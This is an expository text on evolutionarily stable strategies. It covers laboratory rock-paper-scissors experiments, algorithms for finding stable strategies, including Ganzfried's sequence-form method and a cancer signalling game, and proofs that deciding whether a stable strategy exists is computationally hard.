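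### Rock-paper-scissors in the laboratory

Games with three or more actions are a harder test, because populations can circle a mixture without settling. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, compared two games that add a fourth action, "Dumb", to rock-paper-scissors. In the only equilibrium of each game, players choose Dumb half the time. Under common models of learning, this equilibrium is stable in one game and unstable in the other. When learning diverges from the unstable equilibrium, the models predict a cycle among the other three actions, so the average over that cycle, called the TASP, gives Dumb no weight.

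They also varied the size of the payoffs, since higher stakes should increase instability. With high stakes, players of the unstable game used Dumb less often and were further from equilibrium than players in the other treatments, as the theory predicts. But they still used it far more than the TASP implies. The difference between the games supports the view that stability affects how people end up playing, but it does not show that people abandon an unstable mixture completely.

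A second experiment, reported in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock--Paper--Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2014), tracked cycles in populations of 8 people. Each person played against all the others at once, while a coloured map on the screen showed which choices were currently profitable. When players could adjust their strategies only slowly, the population moved in distinct cycles, with the size, frequency and direction that learning models predict. When they could adjust instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic. In control treatments, where everybody chose at the same time in separate rounds, the experimenters found weak cycles or none. A later reanalysis corrected two errors in the original cycle counts and found significant cycles in those treatments.

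Average play was fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, but this is weak evidence that the population was settling there. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where t = 0, the replicator dynamics move the population around a closed loop that never approaches the equal mixture, yet the average over a loop is exactly that mixture. Each action's share returns to its starting value after a full loop, so every action must have earned the same average payoff as the population. Because payoffs are linear in the shares, all actions earn the same against the time-averaged population, and only the equal mixture has that property.

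Cycles alone also don't show that a mixture is unstable, because populations can circle a stable mixture as they approach it. With t = −0.1, the replicator dynamics reduce the distance from the equal mixture by only about 30% per cycle. In a group of 8, one person switching actions changes the shares of two actions by 12.5 percentage points each, enough to start a new cycle. To distinguish stable mixtures from unstable ones, researchers have to measure whether the cycles shrink and how large they remain. Testing evolutionary stability itself would require a game like the three-action example above, played once by people who must each choose a single action and once by people who can commit to a mixture.

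## Procedures for finding stable strategies

A game has infinitely many mixed strategies, so they cannot all be tested for stability one by one. If the game has few actions, searching through the possible supports finds every candidate worth testing. Games with many actions or several stages need other methods, most of which can miss some stable strategies.

### Searching through the supports

A game with n actions has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of actions, and the support of an ESS is one of them. For each set M, the search looks for a mixture x and a number v such that

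- x plays only actions in M, and its probabilities sum to one
- every action in M earns exactly v against x
- every other action earns at most v against x.

Any such x is a symmetric equilibrium. With a single opponent, an action's payoff against x is a weighted sum of the probabilities in x, so all the conditions are linear and a computer can find a solution quickly by linear programming. Etessami and Lochbihler use the same linear program. The next step is to test any solution for stability.

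The program needs to be solved only once for each support M. If two different strategies x and y both solve it, each plays only best responses to the other, so by the Bishop-Cannings theorem neither is an ESS. An ESS with support M is therefore the program's only solution, and the computer will find it. If there are several solutions, whichever one the computer returns will fail the stability test. This reasoning fails with three or more players because an ESS can then share its support with an unstable equilibrium, as Ganzfried (2025) points out in *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Multiplayer Games*.

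The Bishop-Cannings theorem also shortens the list. If the search starts with the smallest sets, every equilibrium it finds, stable or not, eliminates all larger sets that contain its support. In a game with 20 actions, a single pure equilibrium cuts the list from 1,048,575 sets to 524,287.

### A worked search

| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
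|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

This game has seven sets to consider.

| Set | Result |
|---|---|
| {1} | Action 1 earns 2 against itself and the others earn 0, so it is a strict equilibrium and an ESS |
| {2} | No equilibrium, because action 3 earns 3 against action 2 |
| {3} | No equilibrium, because action 2 earns 3 against action 3 |
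| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | Eliminated, because they contain action 1 |
| {2, 3} | Equilibrium (0, 1/2, 1/2) |

For the set {2, 3}, let x play action 2 with probability q. Action 2 then earns 3(1 − q) and action 3 earns 3q, so q = ½ and v = 3/2. Action 1 earns 0 against x, so x is an equilibrium with no unused best responses. The two-action inequality holds because 0 + 0 < 3 + 3, so x is an ESS.

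The game therefore has two ESSs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), and the search solved only four linear programs. It did not examine the equilibrium that uses all three actions, (3/7, 2/7, 2/7), which is unstable. Each action earns 6/7 against this mixture, but mutants who always play action 1 earn 2 against each other, while residents earn only 6/7 against them.

The search is fastest when a game has an ESS with a small support and only one ESS is needed. It is slowest when the game has no ESS, because it must then check every set it cannot eliminate. Medium-sized supports also slow the search because there are so many of them. With 20 actions, there are 190 pairs but 184,756 sets of ten.

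Williams (1987), in *Evolution, games theory and polyhedra*, found the equilibria from the corners of a convex polyhedron and then picked out the ESSs. The corners are enough because every ESS is at one. The pairs (x, v) for which no action earns more than v against x form a polyhedron, and the linear program for a set M describes one of its faces. An ESS is the only point on its face, so it is a corner.

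### Bomze's procedure

The determinant check determines whether an equilibrium with no unused best responses is an ESS. Bomze's 1992 algorithm finds every ESS of a game, including those with unused best responses. Let Q be the matrix −D from the stability test, after averaging each pair of entries d_ij and d_ji. The algorithm checks whether v'Qv is positive for every non-zero v that a mutant can produce, meaning every v whose entries for unused best responses are not negative.

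The elimination step removes one support action, r, from Q. If q_rr is zero or negative, the equilibrium fails, because a mutant can change the probability of r alone. If q_rr is positive, the mutant does best with one particular value of v_r, which depends on its other entries. Substituting that value and multiplying by q_rr leaves a smaller matrix with entries

q_rr q_ij − q_ri q_rj.

The equilibrium is an ESS exactly when the smaller matrix passes the same test. The step repeats until only unused best responses remain.

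In the earlier four-action game, where the ESS plays actions 1 and 2 half the time each, Q has rows (2, −2, −2), (−2, 3, 4) and (−2, 4, 3). Removing action 1 leaves a matrix with 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 on the diagonal and 2 × 4 − 4 = 4 off it. All its entries are positive, so v'Qv is positive for every permitted v and the mixture is an ESS. In general, the remaining matrix has to be strictly copositive. With k unused best responses, checking this may require looking at all 2ᵏ − 1 of their nonempty subsets.

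Each elimination step multiplies entries by one another, so the number of digits can roughly double. Starting from two-digit entries, ten steps could produce numbers with about 2,000 digits. Etessami and Lochbihler could not rule out such exponential growth, so they could not use Bomze's algorithm to bound the difficulty of the problem. If Q has whole-number entries, the standard remedy while support actions remain is to divide each new entry by the previous step's q_rr. The result is always a whole number, and the number of digits grows only gradually.

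Etessami and Lochbihler replaced elimination with a set of quadratic programs. If an equilibrium has m best responses, a mutant's departure from it is a vector w with m − 1 entries. Each program constrains one entry to be either at least 1 or at most −1, and is used to find a permitted w with w'Dw ≥ 0. Any w that breaks the stability condition can be scaled up to meet one of these constraints, so 2(m − 1) programs cover every mutant.

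### Adding errors to best responses

Biologists often model a contest as a long series of decisions that depend on the animals' states, such as their energy reserves. If two animals each have ten possible reserve levels and choose between two actions, a strategy must specify an action for each of the 100 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ pure strategies and listing supports is impossible. The usual method starts from a guess, computes the best response to it, moves part of the way towards that response and repeats.

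McNamara, Webb and colleagues identify two weaknesses of this method in *A general technique for computing evolutionarily stable strategies* (1997). The best response usually jumps as the population changes, so the process may never settle. If it does settle, the result may not be a Nash equilibrium.

The Hawk-Dove game with V = 1 and C = 4 shows the first problem. The stable share of Hawks is ¼, and when the share is s, Hawks earn ½ − 2s more than Doves. The best response is therefore to always play Hawk when the share is below ¼ and Dove when it is above. If each round moves the population a tenth of the way towards the best response, the share of Hawks keeps moving between about 22.5% and 32.5%.

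McNamara and colleagues assume that animals make errors when choosing, which turns the jump into a smooth change. For example, an animal might choose Hawk with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/δ)), where g is Hawk's payoff advantage and δ measures how error-prone the animal is. With δ = 0.1 and the same step size, the share of Hawks settles at 29.4%. With δ = 0.01 it settles at 25.5%, but only if each round moves the population less than about a twentieth of the way. Smaller errors give a more accurate answer but need smaller steps.

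In *A general technique for computing evolutionarily stable strategies*, McNamara and colleagues tested their technique on the Hawk-Dove game because its exact solution is known. They also gave general results for more complex games and argued that errors of this kind are biologically realistic.

Rands, Cowlishaw and colleagues (2008), in *The emergence of leaders and followers in foraging pairs*, used error-prone iteration to solve a game in which two animals choose between foraging and resting, given the reserves of both. When foraging together is safer than foraging alone, the solution is usually a simple rule. An animal forages if its reserves are below a threshold or its partner forages, and otherwise rests. The hungrier animal therefore leads, without needing any special quality to do so.

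Iteration finds at most one strategy from each starting point. In the Stag Hunt, it ends near all stag or all hare, depending on where it starts. Iteration therefore cannot show that a list of ESSs is complete or that a game has none.

### Screening for pure mutants only

Testing whether a strategy x resists pure mutants takes only one check per action. *Optimization-Based Algorithm for Evolutionarily Stable Strategies against Pure Mutations* (2018) uses this to search for such a strategy without listing supports. For each action i, a binary variable records whether i earns less against x than x does or ties with it. If they tie, x must also meet the stability condition against i. A solver then looks for probabilities and binary values that satisfy all these conditions, with a margin of 0.00001 in place of strict inequality.

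The payoff u(x, x) contains products of unknown probabilities, which the solver could not handle directly at the time, so the method approximates them with straight line segments between k points. In a Hawk-Dove game whose ESS plays Hawk 80% of the time, k = 20 gave a Hawk probability of 80.03% in about a quarter of a second. With k = 5, the solver wrongly reported that no solution existed.

The solver failed to find an ESS far more often with three actions than with two. Of 10,000 random two-action games, 7,506 had a pure ESS. The solver found a mixed ESS in 2,454 of the others and failed in the remaining 40, although all 40 must have had one. Of 1,000 random three-action games, 709 had a pure ESS, and the solver found a mixed one in only 39 of the other 291. The 2018 paper leaves open whether the remaining 252 games have an ESS.

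Most of the 291 games without a pure ESS have an ESS that mixes two actions. When a game has no pure ESS, the best response to each action is one of the other actions. With three actions, this gives eight equally likely patterns, and in six of them two actions are best responses to each other. With uniform payoffs, the mixture of those two actions is then an ESS with probability 7/8. Otherwise, the third action earns more against the mixture than the mixture earns against itself. At least 6/8 × 7/8, or about 66%, of the games without a pure ESS therefore have a two-action one. That is about 190 of the 291, so the solver missed roughly 150.

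Searching through supports requires solving at most seven linear programs for a three-action game, and it outperformed the new method in Ganzfried's experiments. Ganzfried expected the new method to do better in games whose ESSs have supports of medium and unknown size.

Even a correct solution may not be an ESS, because a mixed mutant can invade where no pure mutant can. The paper gives an example.

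| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Action B | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Action C | 2 | 4 | 0 |

All three actions earn 2 against A. Neither B nor C alone can invade A, because each earns 0 against itself while A earns 1 against it. But mutants that play B and C with equal probability can invade, because they earn 2 against each other while A earns only 1 against them. This mixture is the game's only ESS. The 2018 method looks for pure solutions before mixed ones, so it would return A instead.

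Checking pure mutants first is still useful, since a candidate that one of them can invade needs no further testing. In Ganzfried's largest three-player games, doing this and accepting strict equilibria immediately avoided the full test for 86% of candidates.

### Games in stages with hidden information

In a game with several stages, a pure strategy specifies an action for every situation a player might face. If players receive one of five private signals and then choose among six actions, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 pure strategies. The number of possible supports is 2⁷⁷⁷⁶ − 1, which has 2,341 digits.

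Ganzfried's algorithm, first posted in December 2025, avoids this list by using the sequence form, which represents a strategy by one number for each sequence of actions the player might take. Each number is the product of the probabilities with which the player chooses the actions in that sequence. The numbers for the actions available at a decision must sum to the number for the sequence that leads there. In the five-signal example, a strategy has 30 such numbers, plus a 1 for the empty sequence. The method requires that players never forget what they knew earlier.

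Payoffs still have the form u(x, y) = x'Ay. Each entry of A is the payoff for a pair of sequences, weighted by the probability of the chance events involved.

The sequence form also removes duplicates that would prevent many mixtures from being ESSs. Suppose a player receives one of two signals and answers with a or b. One mixture plays "always a" and "always b" half the time each. Another plays "a after signal 1, b after signal 2" and the reverse half the time each. Both play a and b equally often after each signal, so they earn the same against every opponent. Neither could be an ESS if they were treated as different mixtures of pure strategies, but the sequence form represents them as the same strategy.

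The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. It finds a symmetric equilibrium. For each sequence i, let s_i be the payoff that the player loses by choosing the last action in i instead of the best one available. In equilibrium x_i s_i = 0 for every i, because players use only actions that cost them nothing. These equations multiply unknowns together, so a linear program is not enough, and the algorithm uses Gurobi, a commercial solver for such problems. After the first equilibrium, it looks for the one farthest from all those already found.
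2. It searches for a successful mutant. Among the strategies y that tie with the resident x and lie at a distance of at least 0.01 from it, the solver finds the one with the smallest u(x, y) − u(y, y). If this exceeds 0.00001, or if no such y exists, the algorithm accepts x as an ESS.

Distance here is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of numbers. The search stops when the squared distance to the farthest new equilibrium falls below 0.001, so any equilibrium it has not found lies within about 0.03 of one it has.

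### The cancer signalling game

Ganzfried's main example models two competing groups of cancer cells during treatment. Therapy is low or high with equal probability, and the cells do not observe which. Each group receives a private signal, which is favourable with probability 0.8 under low therapy and 0.2 under high therapy. The group then chooses to proliferate (P), to proliferate in a drug-resistant form (R) or to become dormant (Q). Proliferating gives the highest payoff under low therapy, while resistance and dormancy help cells survive high therapy.

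The algorithm found seven symmetric equilibria in 0.287 seconds. In all of them, cells proliferate after a favourable signal. The equilibria differ only in how cells respond to an unfavourable one.

| Response to an unfavourable signal | ESS? |
|---|---|
| P | Yes |
| R | Yes |
| Q | Yes |
| 0.5 R + 0.5 Q | No |
| 0.592 P + 0.204 R + 0.204 Q | No |
| 0.753 P + 0.247 R | No |
| 0.753 P + 0.247 Q | No |

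The mutant search found a successful invader for each of the four mixtures. The Bishop-Cannings theorem rules out all four without a search, because each includes a response that is an equilibrium on its own. The theorem applies to the sequence form because its proof requires only linear payoffs. For future versions, Ganzfried proposes using a linear program to identify strict equilibria and accept them immediately.

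### Timings and tolerances

Ganzfried also generated 25 random games of the same type for each of 16 combinations of two to five signals and three to six actions, and ran all the computations on a laptop. Four of the combinations show the trend.

| Signals | Actions | Pure strategies | Median time (seconds) | Mean time (seconds) | Equilibria per game | ESSs per game | Games with an ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
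| 2 | 3 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 80% |
| 3 | 4 | 64 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 5.24 | 1.44 | 76% |
| 4 | 5 | 625 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 6.24 | 1.28 | 68% |
| 5 | 6 | 7,776 | 21.1 | 165.2 | 11.56 | 0.96 | 44% |

A few hard games account for most of the mean time in the largest class. Judging by these times, the method can handle games far too large for a search through supports.

The counts are less reliable. Almost every game of this kind has an odd number of symmetric equilibria, like the three in the Stag Hunt and the seven in the cancer game, so a set of 25 games should have an odd total. The total is even in eight of the 16 combinations, so the search must have missed or merged at least one equilibrium in each of these.

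The mutant test can also reject an ESS. An ESS's lead over mutants in a given direction is a constant c times the squared distance between the two strategies. At a distance of 0.01 the lead is 0.0001c, so the test accepts an ESS only if c is above 0.1 in every direction. The Hawk-Dove mixture with V = 2 and C = 4 passes, with c = 1.

In games with signals, c can be much smaller, because a mutant that behaves differently after one signal meets its own new behaviour only when both players receive that signal. With payoffs between −1 and 1, as in the random games, c for a mixture of two actions is at most twice the probability that both receive it. If there were five equally likely signals that carried no information about the hidden state, that probability would be 4%, so c could not exceed 0.08 and the test would reject every mixed ESS. Signals in the random games are not equally likely, so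 some mixtures can pass, but the test may still explain part of the fall from 80% to 44% in the share of games found to have an ESS. A smaller payoff margin would help, but Ganzfried chose one well above the solver's error tolerance of 0.000001.

### A leader facing an evolving population

In 2026 Ganzfried adapted the search through supports to games in which a leader, such as a physician treating a tumour, commits to a strategy and a population of followers then evolves. The leader's strategy determines the followers' payoff matrix, and the followers must settle on an ESS of the resulting game. If there are several, an optimistic leader assumes the followers will reach the one best for the leader, and a pessimistic leader assumes they will reach the worst.

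Requiring the followers to play an ESS can change the payoff the leader should expect. Suppose the followers earn 1 if both play action 2 and 0 otherwise, while the leader earns 1 from followers who play action 1 and 0 from those who play action 2. Always playing action 1 is an equilibrium for the followers, but mutants who play action 2 can invade. The only ESS is to play action 2, which gives the leader 0.

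For each follower support, the optimistic version of the algorithm finds the leader strategy and follower equilibrium that together are best for the leader. If a mutant can invade that equilibrium, the algorithm adds a constraint that excludes it and solves the problem again. The result is optimal only among ESSs that give every action in their support at least a set minimum probability and that pass a stricter stability test. That test treats nearly best responses as best responses and requires the resident to outperform mutants at a given distance from it by a minimum margin.

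Ganzfried's cancer-treatment experiment used a related method for resistance levels that vary continuously, with a weaker stability condition that allows neutral mutants. It found a treatment with a quality-of-life score of 0.616, compared with 0.598 under an earlier formulation. The earlier formulation excluded the better treatment because it required zero growth even for cell types absent from the tumour, so the gain does not come from requiring stability.

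## How hard it is to decide whether a stable strategy exists

Searching through the supports takes too long in games with many actions, and the faster procedures can miss stable strategies. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the input, gives strong evidence that no procedure is both fast and reliable on every game.

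### Short proofs

In complexity theory, a method is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such a method. For ESSs, the input is the payoff matrix. Trying every support is not fast, because each extra action doubles the number of supports.

Some problems have no known fast method although their solutions are easy to check. One example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Conitzer gives the example "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂)", which is true if x₁ is true and x₂ is false. An assignment is quick to check, but a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments to try. The class NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer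 can check in polynomial time, which for satisfiability is an assignment that makes the formula true.

The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" answer has such a proof. A clique in a graph is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other. "Does this graph have no clique of size k?" is in coNP, because a clique of size k proves that the answer is "no".

A reduction from problem B to problem A quickly translates every case of B into a case of A with the same answer, so a fast method for A would also give a fast method for B. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether a graph has a clique of a given size. A fast method for either would mean P = NP, which most researchers doubt but nobody has disproved.

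The class Σ₂ᴾ ("sigma two P") contains problems of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, some easily checked statement holds?" The standard example is to decide, for a formula whose variables are split into two groups, whether the first group can be set so that the formula is true however the second is set. Knowing the right choice does not give a short proof, because there can be exponentially many replies to check. Σ₂ᴾ contains both NP and coNP.

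Deciding whether a game has an ESS means deciding whether some strategy x resists invasion by every mutant y. To check that x is a Nash equilibrium, it is enough to compare x with each pure strategy. That is not enough for an ESS, because a successful mutant may be a mixture of best responses that x never plays, and there are many possible combinations.

The definition of Σ₂ᴾ requires choices and replies with short descriptions, but strategies and mutants range over infinite sets. *A Note on the Computational Hardness of Evolutionary Stable Strategies* (Nisan, 2006) shows that short descriptions are enough. Once the support of an ESS is known, linear equations determine its probabilities, so these are fractions of moderate length. The same is true of the most dangerous mutant, the one with the largest u(y, y) − u(x, y).

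### Checking, deciding and counting

Checking whether a given strategy is an ESS, deciding whether a game has one, and counting how many it has are different tasks. Their difficulty also depends on whether unused best responses are allowed.

| Task | Any ESS | Regular ESS |
|---|---|---|
| Check a given strategy | coNP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Decide whether one exists | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | NP-complete |
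| Count them | #P-hard | #P-complete |

#P is the class of problems that ask how many short proofs a "yes" answer has, such as how many assignments satisfy a formula. Most of the results in the table come from Etessami and Lochbihler, who circulated them in 2004 and published them in 2008. They left open exactly how hard it is to decide whether a game has an ESS, and Conitzer settled that question in 2013.

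The upper bounds on complexity follow from the tests and searches described earlier. Given the support of a regular ESS, the linear program and the determinant check can confirm in polynomial time that the ESS exists. Deciding whether a game has a regular ESS is therefore in NP.

If an ESS has unused best responses, the extended support still identifies the candidate, but Etessami and Lochbihler test its stability with quadratic programs instead of the determinant check. Stephen Vavasis had proved that quadratic programming is in NP, so if a mutant can invade, there is a short proof that it can. Checking whether a strategy is an ESS is therefore in coNP, and deciding whether a game has an ESS is in Σ₂ᴾ.

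### Cliques as mutants

To show that checking whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable is as hard as any problem in coNP, Etessami and Lochbihler built a game in which successful mutants correspond to large cliques of a graph. They relied on a theorem that Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965, which can be stated as a game between two players. Each player names a vertex, and both earn 1 if the vertices are joined and 0 otherwise. If the largest clique has d vertices, the highest average payoff in a population is 1 − 1/d.

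Playing the vertices of a largest clique equally often achieves this payoff, because two players then earn 1 unless they name the same vertex. To see that no mixture does better, suppose that a mixture x plays two vertices i and j that are not joined. Shifting probability δ from j to i changes the average payoff by

2δ[u(i, x) − u(j, x)],

with no δ² term, because i and j earn nothing against themselves or each other. So all the probability on one of the two can move to the other without lowering the average. Repeating this leaves a mixture whose support is a clique. If it has c vertices, the average payoff is 1 − Σx_i², which is at most 1 − 1/c and therefore at most 1 − 1/d.

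The game adds three actions, a, b and c, to the vertices of the graph. The number k is the clique size in question.

| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays vertex j | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b or c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex i | 1 if joined to j, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Action a | 1 − 1/k | 1 | 0 |
| Action b or c | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only action a can be an ESS:

- Actions b and c are duplicates, so no ESS uses them.
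- A mixture of vertices alone earns less than 1 against itself, while b earns 1 against it, so it is not an equilibrium.
- A mixture of a and some vertices earns 1 against a, which is also what a earns against itself. Mutants who always play a therefore defeat the stability condition.

Action a is an equilibrium, and every vertex earns as much against a as a does. Mutants who play only vertices can earn up to 1 − 1/d against each other, while residents earn 1 − 1/k against them. If mutants also play a some of the time, the difference between these payoffs shrinks but keeps its sign, so they need no separate check. Action a is therefore an ESS exactly when d < k, meaning that the graph has no clique of size k.

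If the graph is a ring of four vertices and k = 3, the largest clique has two vertices, so mutants earn at most ½ against each other. Residents, who play *a*, earn ⅔ against the mutants, so *a* is stable. Adding one diagonal creates a triangle. Mutants who play its three corners equally often earn ⅔ against each other, the same as residents earn against them, and the game has no ESS.

The reduction shows that deciding whether an evolutionarily stable strategy exists is coNP-hard. It also shows that checking whether a given strategy is evolutionarily stable is coNP-hard, because the candidate is always the same pure strategy and the only hard part is determining whether a mutant can invade it.

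### Satisfying assignments as stable strategies

In another game, Etessami and Lochbihler made the stable strategies hard to find rather than the mutants. They start from a formula that joins several clauses by "and", where each clause is a list of literals joined by "or" and a literal is a variable or its negation. The actions are the literals and the clauses. With n variables, the payoffs are as follows:

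- A literal earns 1 against a literal of another variable, 0 against itself and −2 against its own negation.
- A clause earns −1 against a literal it contains and 1 − 1/n against any other literal.
- Every action earns −1 against a clause.

For the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂)", the game has six actions.

| Payoff to the row player | x₁ | not x₁ | x₂ | not x₂ | Either clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
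| x₁ | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| not x₁ | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| not x₂ | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Clause "x₁ or x₂" | −1 | ½ | −1 | ½ | −1 |
| Clause "not x₂" | ½ | ½ | ½ | −1 | −1 |

No ESS uses a clause. If residents play a clause only part of the time, mutants who always play it earn −1 against each other, the same as residents earn against them. If residents always play it, mutants who play one of its literals do as well against residents as residents do, but earn 0 against each other while residents earn −1 against them.

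When both players choose literals, they receive the same payoff. If a mixture of literals gives total probability p_v to variable v, its average payoff against itself is 1 − Σp_v², minus a penalty if it plays both a literal and its negation. The maximum is 1 − 1/n, reached only by mixtures that play one literal of each variable with probability 1/n.

Every ESS has this form. It must include a literal of every variable, because a literal of a missing variable would earn 1 against every resident. A mutant can play one of the resident's literals for each variable, each with probability 1/n. This mutant earns as much against the resident as the resident earns against itself. Because the payoffs among literals are symmetric, the resident earns at most 1 − 1/n against the mutant, while the mutant earns exactly 1 − 1/n against itself. The resident is therefore unstable unless it is identical to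 the mutant.

The remaining candidates are mixtures that correspond to assignments of true and false, and the clauses determine which are stable. A clause with no true literal earns 1 − 1/n against the mixture, as much as the mixture itself. It can then invade as a mutant, because mutants and residents both earn −1 against it. A clause with a true literal earns less, so it cannot invade. In the example, if residents play x₁ and "not x₂" half the time each, they earn ½ against each other and both clauses earn −¼ against them. If residents play x₁ and x₂ instead, the clause "not x₂" earns ½, so the mixture is not stable.

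The ESSs of the game therefore match the satisfying assignments one for one, and all of them are regular. Deciding whether a regular ESS exists is thus NP-hard, and it is NP-complete because it is also in NP. Counting ESSs is #P-hard, because counting satisfying assignments is #P-complete.

### Finding one when it exists

Ganzfried points out that the result for existence does not settle how hard it is to compute an ESS in a game known to have one. The satisfiability game gives a partial answer. If an algorithm found an ESS in polynomial time in every game that has one, we could run it on the game for any formula, stop it at its time limit, and check whether its output corresponds to a satisfying assignment. This would decide satisfiability in polynomial time, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

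An approximate answer can be just as hard to find. Etessami and Lochbihler proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always approximate every probability in an ESS to within 1/m, where m is the number of actions. In the satisfiability game, each probability in an ESS is either 0 or 1/n, and 1/n is more than 2/m because m is more than 2n. If every error were below 1/m, rounding would therefore show which literals the ESS plays, and so give the assignment.

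The result does not rule out methods whose error stays fixed, for example at 0.01, as the number of actions grows, and neither does the satisfiability game. If the formula has 100 variables, playing all 200 literals equally often gives each a probability of 0.005. This strategy is within 0.005 of every ESS but gives no information about which assignment satisfies the formula.

### Nisan's game

Nisan found a simpler game that combines both kinds of difficulty. It has one action for each vertex and one extra action, 0.

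| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays vertex j | Opponent plays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex i | 1 if joined to j, ½ if i = j, otherwise 0 | 1 − 1/(2k) |
| Action 0 | 1 − 1/(2k) | 1 − 1/(2k) |

With ½ on the diagonal, the Motzkin–Straus maximum becomes 1 − 1/(2d), and only equal mixtures over cliques of size d reach it.

- If d > k, an equal mixture over a largest clique is an ESS. It earns more against itself than action 0 earns against it, and any vertex outside the clique earns at most 1 − 1/d.
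- If d < k, action 0 is an ESS, because mutants who play vertices earn less against each other than action 0 earns against them.
- If d = k, there is no ESS. Mixtures of vertices can earn as much against each other as action 0 earns against them, so action 0 fails. Any other equilibrium earns exactly 1 − 1/(2k) against itself, and action 0 can invade it by drift because it earns the same in every encounter.

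So the game has an ESS exactly when the graph's largest clique does not have size k. This happens if the graph has a clique of size k + 1, which is an NP condition, or if it has no clique of size k, which is a coNP condition. Problems that join an NP condition and a coNP condition by "or" form the class coDP, and Nisan's reduction shows that deciding whether an ESS exists is coDP-hard. The reduction also gives another proof that checking whether a given strategy is an ESS is coNP-complete.

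### Conitzer's proof

Conitzer closed the remaining gap with a problem that has the same form as the ESS question. It involves a graph and a set of switches, each with several settings. Each vertex belongs to one setting of one switch, and setting all the switches selects the vertices that belong to the chosen settings. The min-max clique problem is to decide whether every way of setting the switches selects vertices that contain a clique of size k. Ker-I Ko and Chih-Long Lin had shown that this is as hard as any problem of the form "for every choice, there is a reply". The opposite problem, deciding whether some way of setting the switches avoids such a clique, is therefore Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

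The game has one action for each setting, one for each vertex and an extra action s₀. Let q = 2 − 1/N.

| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays a setting | Opponent plays a vertex | Opponent plays s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 1 if the same setting, 0 if another setting of the same switch, 2 if a different switch | q | q |
| Vertex | 0 if another setting of the vertex's own switch, otherwise q | qk/(k − 1) if joined, otherwise 0 | 0 |
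| s₀ | q | 0 | 0 |

Suppose for now that an ESS may use only settings. Action s₀ earns q against any mixture of settings, so the mixture must earn at least q against itself. If it gives probability x_ij to setting j of switch i, and p_i to switch i in total, it earns

2(1 − Σp_i²) + Σx_ij² ≤ 2 − Σp_i² ≤ 2 − 1/N = q.

Both inequalities hold with equality only if the mixture plays one setting of each switch with probability 1/N, so each candidate corresponds to a way of setting the switches.

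The mutants that tie with a candidate play its settings, s₀ or the vertices that the settings select. Residents earn q against all of them. By the Motzkin–Straus theorem, mutants who play only selected vertices earn at most

q × k/(k − 1) × (1 − 1/c)

against each other, where c is the size of the largest clique among those vertices. This is below q exactly when c < k. Conitzer shows that adding s₀ or settings to the mixture does not help the mutants. The candidate is therefore stable exactly when its settings select no clique of size k.

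Conitzer's example has two switches with two settings each, one vertex for each setting, and k = 2. Action s₁₂ is setting 2 of switch 1, and v₁₂ is its vertex. The three edges join v₁₁ to v₂₁, v₁₁ to v₂₂, and v₁₂ to v₂₂.

| | s₁₁ | s₁₂ | s₂₁ | s₂₂ | v₁₁ | v₁₂ | v₂₁ | v₂₂ | s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁₁ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| s₁₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
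| s₂₁ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| s₂₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| v₁₁ | 3/2 | 0 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| v₁₂ | 0 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| v₂₁ | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂₂ | 3/2 | 3/2 | 0 | 3/2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s₀ | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Playing s₁₂ and s₂₁ half the time each is an ESS. It earns 3/2 against itself, and v₁₂, v₂₁ and s₀ also earn 3/2 against it. The other two settings earn 1, and the other two vertices earn ¾. Since v₁₂ and v₂₁ are not joined, mutants who play them earn 0 against each other, while residents earn 3/2 against them. Playing s₁₁ and s₂₁ half the time each is not stable, because v₁₁ and v₂₁ are joined. Mutants who play v₁₁ and v₂₁ equally often earn 3/2 against each other, the same as residents earn against them.

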